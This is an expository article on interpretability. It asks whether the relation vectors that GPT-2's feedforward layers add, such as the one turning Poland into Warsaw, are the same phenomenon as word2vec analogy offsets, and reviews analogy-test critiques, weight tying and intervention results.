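# Relation vectors in transformers and word-embedding analogy offsets: are they the same phenomenon?

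## The two kinds of vector and what "the same" could mean

Computer models of language work with vectors, which are lists of usually a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. A vector can also be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A word embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word. In 2013, researchers at Google showed that differences between word embeddings can represent relations between words. For example, subtracting the vector for Poland from the vector for Warsaw and adding the vector for China should give a vector close to the one for Beijing. The difference between Warsaw and Poland works like an arrow from a country to its capital.

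A decade later, researchers found a similar vector in transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied GPT-2 Medium, a language model that OpenAI published in 2019. They reported that when it answers a question about the capital of Poland, one of its later layers adds a vector that switches the leading candidate from Poland to Warsaw, and that the same vector can turn China into Beijing. The title suggests that this is the 2013 vector again, but in the text they more cautiously describe "at least a qualitative similarity" between the two kinds of model. How much more we can claim depends on what each vector is and what we mean by "the same".

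### Word embeddings and static offsets

Word embeddings rest on the idea that words with similar contexts tend to have related meanings. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, traces this idea to the linguist Zellig Harris, who suggested it in 1954. One way to use it is to train a neural network to predict a word's context from the word, or the word from its context, and keep the vectors the network learns.

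The Google software that did this, word2vec, has two training schemes, which Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*. The continuous bag-of-words scheme averages the vectors of the surrounding words to predict the word in the middle. Skip-gram predicts the surrounding words from the middle word. Both leave out the non-linear hidden layer of earlier neural language models, so the prediction depends on the vectors in a simple way.

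Skip-gram gives every word two vectors. The input vector $v_w$ serves when $w$ is the word that does the predicting, and the output vector $v'_w$ serves when $w$ is a candidate for prediction. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, wrote the probability that a word $O$ appears near a word $I$ as

$$p(O \mid I) = \frac{\exp(v'_O \cdot v_I)}{\sum_w \exp(v'_w \cdot v_I)}$$

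The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is large when two long vectors point the same way. The exponentials and the division, together called the softmax, turn these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, so in practice word2vec uses substitutes that need less computation. In one of these, hierarchical softmax, the output vectors belong to the nodes of a tree rather than to words, so each word has only an input vector. Whichever version they use, word2vec users normally do their arithmetic on input vectors.

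A static offset is the difference between the fixed embeddings of two related words, here $v_{\text{Warsaw}} - v_{\text{Poland}}$. "Static" means that a word has one vector in every sentence, so that "bank" gets a single vector for the river and the institution. The formula gives the offset a definite meaning. For any context word $w$,

$$v'_w \cdot (v_{\text{Warsaw}} - v_{\text{Poland}}) = \log \frac{p(w \mid \text{Warsaw})}{p(w \mid \text{Poland})} + k$$

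where $k$ is the same for every $w$. The offset records how the company that Warsaw keeps differs from the company that Poland keeps. If Beijing's company differs from China's in roughly the same way, one should expect a roughly equal offset, although nobody told the network what a capital is.

To check for such equality, researchers use the parallelogram test. Given "a is to b as c is to what?", they compute b − a + c and find the word, other than a, b and c, whose vector makes the smallest angle with the result. The test is much more reliable for some relations than for others. Mikolov and colleagues described the regularities behind it as "linear translations". In geometry, a translation moves every point by the same amount in the same direction.

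### How a transformer gets from Poland to Warsaw

A transformer such as GPT-2 predicts the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each token enters as its input embedding, a row of a matrix $W_E$. From then on the model keeps a running vector at every position in the text, and each layer adds something to it. In the notation of *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025),

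$$h^{i+1} = h^i + F^i(h^i)$$

where $h^i$ is the running vector when it reaches layer $i$ and $F^i$ is whatever that layer computes. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream.

Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part (FFN), and both add their outputs to the residual stream. Attention collects information from earlier positions, weighting some more heavily than others. The FFN works on each position separately. It reads the current vector $x$, computes an output $o$, and adds it to get $x + o$. In the Poland question, the model predicts the answer at the last position in the prompt. The word "Poland" comes earlier, so attention has to move information about the country to the last position before an FFN can use it there.

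After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ that holds one output vector $u_w$ for each token $w$. The inner product $u_w \cdot x$ is the token's score, or logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This final step has the same form as skip-gram's prediction rule.

Skip-gram and transformers differ considerably in what happens before the softmax. In skip-gram, the vector for Poland goes straight into the softmax, so the word's input embedding is also the state that is multiplied by the output vectors. In a transformer, dozens of layers may separate the two. The input embedding of Poland is fixed, as in word2vec, but the unembedding is applied to the final state, which depends on the whole prompt. No single vector in a transformer therefore corresponds to word2vec's $v_{\text{Poland}}$, which is much of why the comparison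 is difficult.

The logit lens gives one meaning to the claim that a state in the middle of the network "represents" Poland. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, applying the model's own unembedding to vectors from intermediate layers, as if the network ended there. In this sense, a state represents Poland if the lens gives Poland the highest score. As nostalgebraist points out, this is not guaranteed to work, since a model could perform the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and the lens would then return nonsense. The additive design makes it easy for layers to share one set of coordinates but does not force them to, and Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, caution that intermediate layers often depart from the coordinates of the final one.

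### Weight tying

Some models use one matrix for both ends, setting $W_U = W_E^\top$ (the same numbers, with rows and columns exchanged), which is called weight tying. Press and Wolf recommended it for recurrent language models, an earlier kind of network, in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models* (2016). Tying saves a lot of space in small models. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that the two matrices make up over 73% of the parameters of Pythia 70M, a small research model that keeps them separate, but only about 9% in the version with 2.8 billion parameters. Bigger models therefore tend to keep the matrices separate, and the Qwen3 family switches from tied to untied between its 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions.

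GPT-2 ties its input and output embedding matrices. GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters on which Merullo and colleagues also tried their method, does not, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists its default setting for tying as "False". So the difference between the embeddings of Warsaw and Poland is a single vector in GPT-2, while GPT-J has two such vectors, one at the input and one at the output. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) points out that similarity between the two matrices reflects training only in an untied model, because tying makes them similar by construction.

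In the Poland example, suppose a feedforward layer in GPT-2 adds a vector pointing along Warsaw minus Poland. We can describe this equally well as word2vec's arithmetic on embeddings or as raising Warsaw's score and lowering Poland's. Any layer that changes the answer from Poland to Warsaw must raise Warsaw's score relative to Poland's. In a tied model, we can't distinguish the two descriptions from the geometry alone.

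### Which vectors to compare

Inside a transformer, at least five vectors could claim to be "the capital-of vector":

- The difference between two input embeddings, Warsaw minus Poland. It is the nearest relative of the static offset, since both subtract fixed entry vectors.
- The difference between the two unembeddings. Its inner product with the final state is exactly the lead of Warsaw over Poland in the scores.
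- The difference between two hidden states, for example the residual stream at some layer when the text mentions Warsaw and when it mentions Poland. This one varies with the layer and with the surrounding text.
- The feedforward relation vector, meaning an FFN output that moves the prediction from an entity to the related entity when one adds it to the entity's state. Merullo and colleagues call it the o vector.
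- A function vector, which is a sum of average attention-head outputs (a head being one of the parallel units of an attention layer) that makes a model carry out a task when one adds it to the model's state.

The list leaves out the word2vec offset because it can't be compared directly with a transformer's vectors. Mikolov and colleagues mostly used vectors of 300 dimensions, while the largest GPT-2 has 1,600, and the angle between vectors in different spaces is undefined. To compare directions, one must either fit a map from one space to the other or use the transformer's own embeddings in place of word2vec's. The second option assumes that those embeddings have offsets of the same kind.

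### Four senses of "the same"

The weakest reading of "the same" concerns form. A relation has the form of a translation if one fixed vector $r$ serves for every pair, so that capital ≈ country + $r$. For static embeddings, this means that Warsaw − Poland and Beijing − China are nearly equal. In a transformer, every layer adds its output, including layers that do something entirely different for each input, so the addition alone is not evidence of a translation. Evidence for one would be a nearly constant $o$ across countries, or at least an $o$ from the Poland prompt that also works for others. The second finding is weaker, because the Poland vector may be good enough for China even if the model normally adds a different one there. Evidence against a translation would be a separate vector for every country, as in a lookup table, or a relation that only a map of the form $x \mapsto Ax + b$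 can capture, where the matrix $A$ changes the state before $b$ is added.

A stricter test is whether the two vectors point in the same direction, which can be measured by the cosine of the angle between the feedforward relation vector and the embedding difference. A cosine of 1 means that they point the same way, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. A value near 1 would show that the directions are the same, while a value no higher than for an unrelated relation would show that they are not. Values in between are harder to interpret. Random vectors in a thousand dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.2 may be far above chance and still leave most of the vector unexplained. The result also depends on whether one uses input or output embeddings and on which inner product defines the angle. Some researchers prefer a causal inner product, which corrects for the spread of the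 unembedding vectors, to the ordinary one.

Two vectors could also have the same origin, meaning that one cause produces both. GPT-2 learns its own embeddings instead of starting from word2vec's, so the two would have converged independently. A common cause is easy to imagine, since both systems learn from the co-occurrence of words and end in a softmax over inner products. Bertolotti and Cazzola (2024), in *By Tying Embeddings You Are Assuming the Distributional Hypothesis*, similarly connect a model's input and output embeddings to word statistics. Words with similar meanings tend to get similar input embeddings, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar output embeddings. Deriving both vectors from the training objective would be good evidence for a common origin, as would training runs in which a change to the text strengthens or weakens both together. Finding feedforward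 relation vectors in a model whose embeddings have no matching offsets would be evidence against it.

If both kinds of vector failed on the same relations, that would be weaker evidence that they are the same phenomenon than it seems. For example, both might fail for "official language of". Adding a fixed vector $r$ sends different points to different points, so no single $r$ can take both Austria and Germany exactly to German unless the two countries have the same vector. Any constant vector has this limitation, however it was obtained.

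The two vectors have the same role if they are used in the same way. In the parallelogram test, a researcher subtracts Poland from Warsaw; word2vec is trained only to predict contexts, and its training never includes this subtraction. The transformer does use the feedforward relation vector in its own computation. That vector would play the offset's role if the model added it to a state representing the country and the unembedding then decoded the sum as the capital, much as the researcher looks up the nearest word. Interventions can test this. Removing the vector should stop the model from giving the capital, and inserting it into an unrelated prompt that ends on a country should make the model give that country's capital. The claim fails if the model still answers correctly without the vector. It also fails if the vector only causes later layers to retrieve the capital, because then the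 sum was never close to Warsaw. Even if the claim holds, the last step differs. The researcher excludes Poland from the candidates, whereas the softmax scores every token, so the added vector has to make Warsaw score higher than Poland.

A toy model with four dimensions and untied matrices shows how the senses come apart.

| Token | Input embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, −1) |
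| Warsaw | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| China | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −1) |
| Beijing | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The input embeddings pass the parallelogram test exactly, with the offset (0, 0, 1, 0) for both pairs. Suppose the state at the end of the prompt is (1, 0, 0, −1). Poland scores 2, China 1, Warsaw 0 and Beijing −1, so the logit lens gives Poland. A feedforward layer then adds (0, 0, 0, 2), which changes the state to (1, 0, 0, 1). Warsaw now leads with 2, and Poland drops to 0. The same addition takes the corresponding state for China to Beijing. The embedding offset and the feedforward vector have the same form, since both are constant translations. But the feedforward vector is perpendicular to the offset of the input embeddings and identical to the difference of the unembeddings, so whether the two have the same direction depends on which embeddings we use for the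 offset.

Conversely, the two kinds of vector can match perfectly in direction for every pair even when there is no shared capital-of vector. Suppose the unembeddings have no regular pattern, so that Warsaw − Poland and Beijing − China point in unrelated directions, and the feedforward layer adds to each country's state exactly that country's difference. The model still names the right capitals, but it does so from a lookup table, and adding Poland's vector to the state for China instead would not produce Beijing except by luck.

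## Word-embedding offsets and what the analogy test shows

Most of the evidence that static offsets represent relations comes from the parallelogram test. A high score can mean that word pairs that share a relation have similar offsets, but it can also come from the way word vectors cluster. We have to separate these two explanations before comparing an offset with anything inside a transformer.

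### The offset method and the 2013 questions

With a, b and c as before, the parallelogram test (also called the offset method) returns the word

$$d^* = \underset{x \notin \{a,b,c\}}{\arg\max}\ \cos(v_x,\ v_b - v_a + v_c), \qquad \cos(u, w) = \frac{u \cdot w}{\|u\|\,\|w\|}$$

Here $\|u\|$ is the length of $u$, and "arg max" picks the vocabulary word whose vector has the largest cosine with the sum. The condition underneath excludes the three question words. Mikolov and colleagues mention this rule only in a parenthesis, although it has a large effect on the results.

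The analogy test uses lists of word pairs for 14 relations, and each question joins two pairs from the same list. For instance, a list of 68 large American cities and their states gives about 2,500 questions. Five relations, such as country and currency, count as semantic and supply 8,869 questions. The other nine, such as singular and plural, count as syntactic and supply 10,675. An answer must match the expected word exactly, so a synonym counts as an error.

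Their best skip-gram vectors, with 1,000 dimensions and 6 billion words of training text, scored 66.1% on the semantic questions and 65.1% on the syntactic ones. Continuous bag-of-words vectors of the same size scored 57.3% and 68.9%. Random guessing from a vocabulary of a million words would get almost nothing right. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which suggests that each pair's offset is a noisy version of something the pairs share.

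Mikolov and colleagues published only semantic, syntactic and total accuracies, which hide differences between relations. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) point out that two of the five semantic relations concern countries and their capitals, and that these two make up 56.72% of the semantic questions. In *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, Linzen (2016) trained new skip-gram vectors, scored the 14 relations separately, and found accuracies from 13% to 90%.

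### When the question words may be answers

Suppose that, in two dimensions, the vectors are man (1, 0), woman (1, 0.2), king (5, 0) and queen (5.1, 0.6). The sum king − man + woman is (5, 0.2). Its cosine is 0.9992 with king, and also with man, which points in the same direction, but only 0.9970 with queen. The exclusion rule removes man, woman and king, which leaves only queen, so the test counts the analogy as solved. The result would be the same if queen were at (5.1, −0.6), where the offset from king to queen points almost opposite to the one from man to woman.

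Real embeddings behave much the same way. When Linzen allowed the question words as answers, the method returned c in 93% of cases and b in 5%. In *Linguistic Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), Contessi, Fosci and Psaila repeated the comparison with word2vec vectors that Google had trained on news text. They generated new word pairs using the lexical database WordNet, lists of countries, and software that inflects words.

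| Relation | Question words barred | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Country and capital | 78.78% | 28.60% |
| Singular and plural animals | 83.14% | 9.44% |
| Adjective and comparative | 81.35% | 11.42% |
| Man and woman | 39.30% | 10.40% |
| Opposites | 12.08% | 2.00% |
| Country and currency | 0.75% | 0.13% |

Contessi and colleagues go too far in concluding that offsets do not encode analogies at all and that the method "often retrieves the desired word by chance". Their vocabulary had about 300,000 words, so chance would almost never produce the right capital, but the method found it in more than a quarter of cases even when the question words were allowed as answers. The table does show that the word nearest to the sum is seldom the right one.

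Linzen grants that the exclusion rule is defensible, because a person who understood the question would not repeat one of its words either. But if the rule, rather than the vectors, prevents such answers, success tells us less about the vectors' geometry. Linzen therefore measured how much the offset adds when the rule is in place. The simplest baseline, which ignores a and b and returns the nearest neighbour of c, solved 70% of the plural questions, since the nearest neighbour of a singular noun is often its plural. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45%.

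The full method beat the baselines in every relation, so the offset contributes something. For vectors trained with a window of five words on either side, the full method averaged 60% accuracy, against 24% for the nearest neighbour of c. With a window of two words, the averages were 53% and 11%. The two-word vectors had the lowest accuracy but gave the most evidence of consistent offsets, because the full method beat the nearest neighbour by 42 points rather than 36.

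The sum might stay so close to c because the offset is too short to reach d, or because it points the wrong way. In the two-dimensional example, the offset from man to woman is too short. It is nearly parallel to the offset from king to queen (their cosine is 0.99) but only a third as long. Contessi and colleagues give a similar explanation for real vectors, arguing that "train" and "trains" are so close that adding their difference to "dog" barely moves it. But Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured the offsets in the Google News vectors and found them about as long as the word vectors themselves.

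The direction must therefore be at fault, and a short calculation shows how well the directions would have to agree. Let $r = v_b - v_a$ be the offset of the example pair and $s = v_d - v_c$ the offset that leads to the right answer. If $v_c$ and $v_d$ have length 1, the sum $v_c + r$ has a larger cosine with $v_d$ than with $v_c$ exactly when

$$r \cdot s > 1 - v_c \cdot v_d = \tfrac{1}{2}\|s\|^2$$

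If the two offsets are equally long, their cosine has to exceed 0.5 (an angle of less than 60°). In the measurements below, the cosine between offsets within a relation is usually far lower.

### Which relations fail

Gladkova and colleagues suspected that the 2013 questions gave too favourable a picture, so they built a more balanced set, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, and it accepts several answers where more than one is right. They tested two kinds of vectors, both built from a table of how often words occur together. GloVe fits vectors to the table, and singular value decomposition (SVD) compresses it. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the 2013 questions scored 28.5% on BATS, and the best SVD vectors scored 22.1%. Both kinds did poorly on much the same relations.

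The SVD vectors scored 77% on countries and capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 28% on countries and languages, 18% on things and their colours, 15% on people and their occupations, and 0% on animals and their shelters. The wrong answer was often a form of a word in the question. For the colour of a potato, with cherry and red as the example pair, the method returned "potatoes".

Many of the weak relations are many-to-one, such as country and language, so no fixed vector can fit them exactly. The parallelogram test is more forgiving, since the sum only has to land nearer to the right word than to any other permitted word. Still, the misses have a minimum size. If $r$ takes two cities in one state to points that miss the state's vector by $e_1$ and $e_2$, then

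$$\|e_1\| + \|e_2\| \geq \|v_{\text{city 1}} - v_{\text{city 2}}\|$$

so at least one of the misses is half the distance between the cities or more. The more the cities differ, the less a constant offset can work.

Linzen found signs of this problem by reversing the questions. The method was right 69% of the time when going from an American city to its state, but only 17% of the time when going from a state to a city. Linzen attributes the drop to the many-to-one mapping, but the inequality alone can't explain it, because reversing a question flips the sign of both offsets and leaves the size of every miss unchanged. Reversal does change which words compete with the correct answer. A state has several large cities near one another in the space, and only one of them counts as correct. Accuracy on common capitals also fell, from 90% to 53%, although each country has one capital, so a relation's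 score can depend on the direction of the question even when the relation isn't many-to-one.

The exclusion rule also makes many-to-one relations harder, because the correct answer can be one of the question words. If the question is "Bolivia is to Spanish as Mexico is to what?", the answer is Spanish, which the rule forbids. This may be why Fournier and colleagues found that word2vec did slightly better on factual relations with the question words allowed (20.3%) than with them barred (19.8%).

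Gladkova and colleagues did not sort their relations by whether they were one-to-one, but their results show that being one-to-one is not enough for success. The SVD vectors scored 2% on pairs of a verb and the noun for its doer, such as "provide" and "provider", and 0% on pairs of a noun and its "-less" form. Rare words may explain some of the low scores on word formation, but the verb and doer pairs are about as frequent as the male and female pairs, which scored 25%.

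Offsets fail on synonyms for another reason. Synonymy is symmetric, so a fixed vector that takes "sofa" to "couch" would also have to take "couch" to "sofa". Only the zero vector does both, so a constant offset can represent a symmetric relation only if the two words have the same embedding.

An embedding may fail the analogy test because its vectors do not capture the relation or because the offset method fails to retrieve it. Gladkova and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

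### How parallel the offsets are

The strongest criticisms concern how much of a score comes from word similarity instead of from the relation. In 2017, Rogers, Drozd and Li, in *The (too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, argued against using offsets either as a model of linguistic relations or as a benchmark, because the offset method and two better-performing alternatives all depend on the similarity of the vectors. Fournier and colleagues made the dependence explicit by expanding the score of the correct answer. Leaving out the normalisation, it is

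$$(v_c + r) \cdot v_d = v_c \cdot v_d + r \cdot s + r \cdot v_c$$

The product $v_c \cdot v_d$ measures how similar Beijing is to China, regardless of any relation. The product $r \cdot s$ measures how well the two offsets agree, which is what the test is meant to detect. The product $r \cdot v_c$ is the same for every candidate answer. In the Google News vectors, the similarity between the two words was large for the 40 BATS relations. The agreement between offsets was positive for all of them but almost always smaller than the word similarity.

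Schluter (2018), in *The word analogy testing caveat*, went further and called the tests "tests over randomness", given the assumptions of the systems that produce the embeddings. Schluter also warned against treating plots that project the vectors into two or three dimensions as evidence of analogies. Fournier and colleagues argue that even measuring the offsets directly can mislead. Training groups words into classes, so country names may fill one region of the space and capitals another. All offsets from the first region to the second will then point in roughly the same direction, whether we pair France with Paris or with Beijing. A shared direction therefore does not show that the embedding matches each country with its own capital.

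Fournier and colleagues separated the two possibilities by shuffling the pairs. They took the average cosine between the offsets of a relation, then reassigned the second words at random, so that France might go with Ottawa, and computed the cosines between the shuffled offsets. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a cosine between true offsets exceeds one between shuffled offsets, so 0.5 means no difference and 1 means perfect separation. The figures below are for word2vec, except in the last column.

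| BATS relation type | Accuracy, question words barred | Accuracy, question words allowed | Mean cosine between offsets | Mean cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency | Pairing consistency, GPT-2 token embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 0.651 |
| Word formation (usual, usually) | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 0.732 |
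| Factual (Greece, Athens) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 0.513 |
| Lexical (sofa, couch) | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 0.508 |

Offsets between randomly drawn words have an average cosine of zero, so every relation type is above that baseline. Shuffled pairs are a better baseline, and factual relations are only slightly above it, with an average cosine between offsets of 0.198 for true pairs and 0.170 for shuffled ones. Pairing words from unrelated factual categories gave 0.260, higher than the real relations. Factual relations score higher than word formation on the analogy test (19.8% against 15.8%), although their offsets are less consistent (0.559 against 0.679).

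If each offset in a relation is scaled to length 1 and split into the relation's average offset and a remainder, the average cosine between offsets is close to the share of the squared length that lies in the average. For inflection, about 30% is common to all pairs and the rest is specific to each pair. For factual relations, the common share is about 20%, and most of that is the general direction from one class of words to the other. When the parallelogram test finds Beijing, the offset mainly moves the point towards capitals, and Beijing is chosen among them in large part because its vector is similar to China's.

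The factual average covers ten relations, and the capital relation does far better on the analogy test than the other nine, so its consistency may well be higher than 0.559. The word2vec offsets are strongly regular for inflection and, on average, weakly regular for facts. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) relies on the 2020 result to conclude that word vectors "genuinely do encode linguistic regularities", but leaves open how training produces them. Co-occurrence statistics offer one possible explanation, which is covered in the analysis of the unembedding.

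The last column gives Fournier and colleagues' results on the same measure for the fixed token embeddings of GPT-2, the model family in which Merullo and colleagues found their capital-city vector. The score for factual relations was 0.513, almost exactly chance. If the capital relation is no exception, GPT-2's embeddings have hardly any consistent capital-city offset for the feedforward vector to match. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the same would hold for its unembeddings. The weakness does not extend to every kind of relation, since GPT-2's embeddings do better than word2vec's on word formation.

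### Analogies that people and language models complete

Psychologists proposed the parallelogram model of how people solve analogies in 1973, before word embeddings existed, and embeddings later made it easy to test on a large scale. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared the model with human judgments of how similar two relations are. It captured some relations better than others, and they argued that the geometry of vector spaces itself limits what it can capture.

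Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, reached a more favourable view of the theory by studying what makes an analogy good instead of which answers people give. They gave 846 analogy questions to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and compared the answers with people's answers from an earlier experiment. A separate group of 390 people rated, on a seven-point scale, how well the relation in each completed pair matched the example. Five of the six models received higher average ratings than people, by 0.08 to 0.18 points. The advantage came mostly from a long tail of poor human answers, and it largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers.

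To see why some answers were better, they measured the cosine between the two offsets in GloVe vectors. This measure involves no search for the nearest word, so excluding the question words can't inflate it. When the models' answers were closer to a parallelogram than the human answers, they tended to lead the human answers by more in the ratings. Greater similarity between the answer and the third word did not go with a larger lead and, if anything, went with a smaller one. Across individual answers, the correlation between parallelism and ratings was only 0.19, so parallelism accounted for less than 4% of the variation in ratings.

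The parallelogram was worse than similarity to the third word alone at predicting which answers people and models would give. Ranking the vocabulary by that similarity put 89% of the models' answers and 84% of the human ones in the top 0.1%, compared with 86% and 78% for the parallelogram. Liu and colleagues note that the parallelogram does better at the very top of the ranking. They also trained a transformation of the GloVe vectors that made the parallelograms more exact, and the model's first guess then matched human answers 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%.

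None of this shows that the language models compute parallelograms. Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement on word representations from every fourth layer of four open models. Parallelism in these representations predicted the ratings much less well than parallelism in GloVe, with standardised coefficients between 0.03 and 0.09, against 0.19 for GloVe. So a model's answers can fit a parallelogram in GloVe's vector space with little sign of one in the model's own, although other tests look for the parallelogram directly in transformer states.

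## The vector that feedforward layers add in GPT-2

By the pairing test, GPT-2's token embeddings have almost no consistent offset for factual relations. GPT-2 can still name many capitals, so some of its layers must map countries to their capitals. Merullo and colleagues traced this mapping to the feedforward layers.

### How a feedforward output changes the scores

In GPT-2 Medium, an FFN output is a list of 1,024 numbers, and nothing labels it "capital of". Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, read such vectors by multiplying them by the unembedding, as the logit lens does with whole states. For every token $w$,

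$$u_w \cdot (x + o) = u_w \cdot x + u_w \cdot o$$

so adding $o$ raises or lowers the score of $w$ by $u_w \cdot o$, whatever $x$ is. GPT-2 also rescales the state before the unembedding, a step that the equation leaves out. Geva and colleagues checked that their findings hold with it.

An FFN assembles its output from stored parts:

$$o = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The inner product with $k_i$ measures how well the state matches a pattern, and $f$ turns the match into a coefficient $m_i$, which scales the "value vector" $v_i$. The smallest GPT-2 has 3,072 value vectors in each of its 12 layers. Each one raises the scores of the same tokens whenever it is active. For example, one raises the scores of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". But the coefficients change with $x$, so the formula doesn't guarantee that Poland and China lead to the same $o$.

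To test whether these readings are meaningful, Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for common themes among the 30 tokens that a vector favours most. In GPT-2, 36.7% of the tokens favoured by value vectors belonged to a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. For complete FFN outputs, the figure was only 11.8% after they excluded themes made up of punctuation and words like "the". The value vectors that make up an FFN output are therefore often interpretable, but their sum seldom is. Value vectors also have the effects that their favoured tokens suggest. When Geva and colleagues permanently switched on ten value vectors that favour harmless words, the share of toxic continuations to a set of provocative prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%.

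They also examined how FFN layers change the top-ranked token, using a 24-layer GPT-2, the same size Merullo and colleagues studied. For each change, they took the ten strongest contributions in the layer. When a token rose to first place and stayed there, these contributions raised its score by 1.3 each on average, and the largest raised it by 8.5. When a token lost first place, the average contribution to its score was only 0.1, and it usually lost its place because other tokens' scores rose above its own. By contrast, a layer that added the offset Warsaw − Poland would normally lower Poland's score as well as raise Warsaw's, because the offset subtracts Poland. These averages come from ordinary Wikipedia sentences and may not hold for questions about capitals.

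### From Poland to Warsaw, layer by layer

Merullo and colleagues gave the models three main tasks: naming the capitals of 248 countries and territories, naming the colour of an object in a list, and giving the past tense of 1,567 verbs. In the colour task, they looked only at whether the model capitalises the answer as the example does ("Brown" for "brown"). Each prompt contains one solved example to show what kind of answer to give.

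They then applied the logit lens after every layer at the position where the answer should appear. GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, numbered 0 to 23. The table shows the leading token for the question about Poland, first when the prompt doesn't contain the answer and then when it states that Warsaw is the capital.

| Layer | Model must remember the answer | Prompt contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St |
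| 15 | Poland | St |
| 16 to 18 | Poland | Warsaw |
| 19 to 23 | Warsaw | Warsaw |

Before layer 12, the lens gives only nonsense. When the model has to recall the answer, Merullo and colleagues divide the remaining layers into three stages. The country becomes the top token during "argument formation", the capital suddenly replaces it during "function application", and the capital remains the top token through the last layer during "saturation".

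Each layer runs attention before its FFN, so the state in layer 19 can also be decoded between the two. It still decoded to Poland after attention, but to Warsaw after the FFN added its output, $o_{19}$. The answer therefore changed when $o_{19}$ was added, although earlier layers may have prepared the change.

Merullo and colleagues saw the same crossing of country and capital in the small, large and extra-large versions of GPT-2, in GPT-J, and in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters. It happens roughly two-thirds of the way through the network, whatever its size. The averages cover only prompts that the models answered correctly, so they do not show how wrong answers arise. The pattern looks sharper in larger models, but the researchers suggest that this may be because more layers give more points at which to measure it.

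### Moving the vector to another context

The layer trace shows what $o_{19}$ does for Poland, but not whether the vector contains the relation "capital of" or only the answer "Warsaw". To find out, Merullo and colleagues saved the vector, which they call $o_{\text{city}}$, and used it in a text with no mention of capitals. The text repeats a pattern of random words and a country, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". A model that continues the pattern will predict "China", so the state at the last position represents China, and nothing in the text suggests "Beijing" as a continuation.

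They then discarded the FFN outputs of layers 18 to 23 and put the saved vector in their place. If $a_i$ is the attention output of layer $i$, the state develops as

$$x_{i+1} = x_i + a_i + o_{\text{city}}, \qquad i = 18, \dots, 23$$

so the model receives the same vector six times. In the China example, Beijing rose to first place. The table gives the results for whole test sets, including some with a different kind of input from the one that supplied the vector. The ranks are positions in a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

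| Test | Rank of correct answer, normal run | Rank with the vector | Correct answer in first place | Vector had no real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 10 | 3 | 21.3% | 37% |
| Capitals of US states | 17 | 4 | not given | 20% |
| Capitalising colours | 5 | not given | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense of verbs | 7 | 3 | 7.8% | 19% |
| Past tense, 128 irregular verbs | 6 | 3 | not given | 22% |

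Merullo and colleagues conclude that such vectors "consistently apply the expected functions". The ranks of the correct answers improve in every test, but the vector puts the right capital first for only about one country in five.

The ranks come from averages of the reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second place and so on. First places dominate these averages. An average rank of 3 corresponds to an average reciprocal rank of about 0.33. For countries, the 21.3% of answers in first place contribute 0.213 of that, and the remaining answers average about 0.15, which corresponds to sixth or seventh place. For verbs, first places contribute only 0.078, so the remaining answers average about 0.28, which corresponds to third or fourth place. The vector for capitals often works completely or hardly at all, while the one for verbs usually brings the right form close to first place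 but not into it.

If the vector merely contained the answer to the Poland question, it would have produced Warsaw instead of Beijing. However, the vector adds the same score $u_w \cdot o_{\text{city}}$ to a given token $w$ in every context. It may favour all capitals over other words, but it can't directly favour Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland. That choice has to come from the rest of the state, including anything that the later attention layers do in response to the vector.

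The normal runs suggest that the state already contains much of the information needed to produce the capital. Without an added vector, the right capital has an average rank of 10, so the vector only has to raise it above a few competitors, including the country's own name. In the parallelogram test, too, Beijing is chosen largely because it is similar to China. The errors also fit this explanation. In most failures the country's name still ranks first, but occasionally a wrong city does, as when the model gave Vienna for Armenia.

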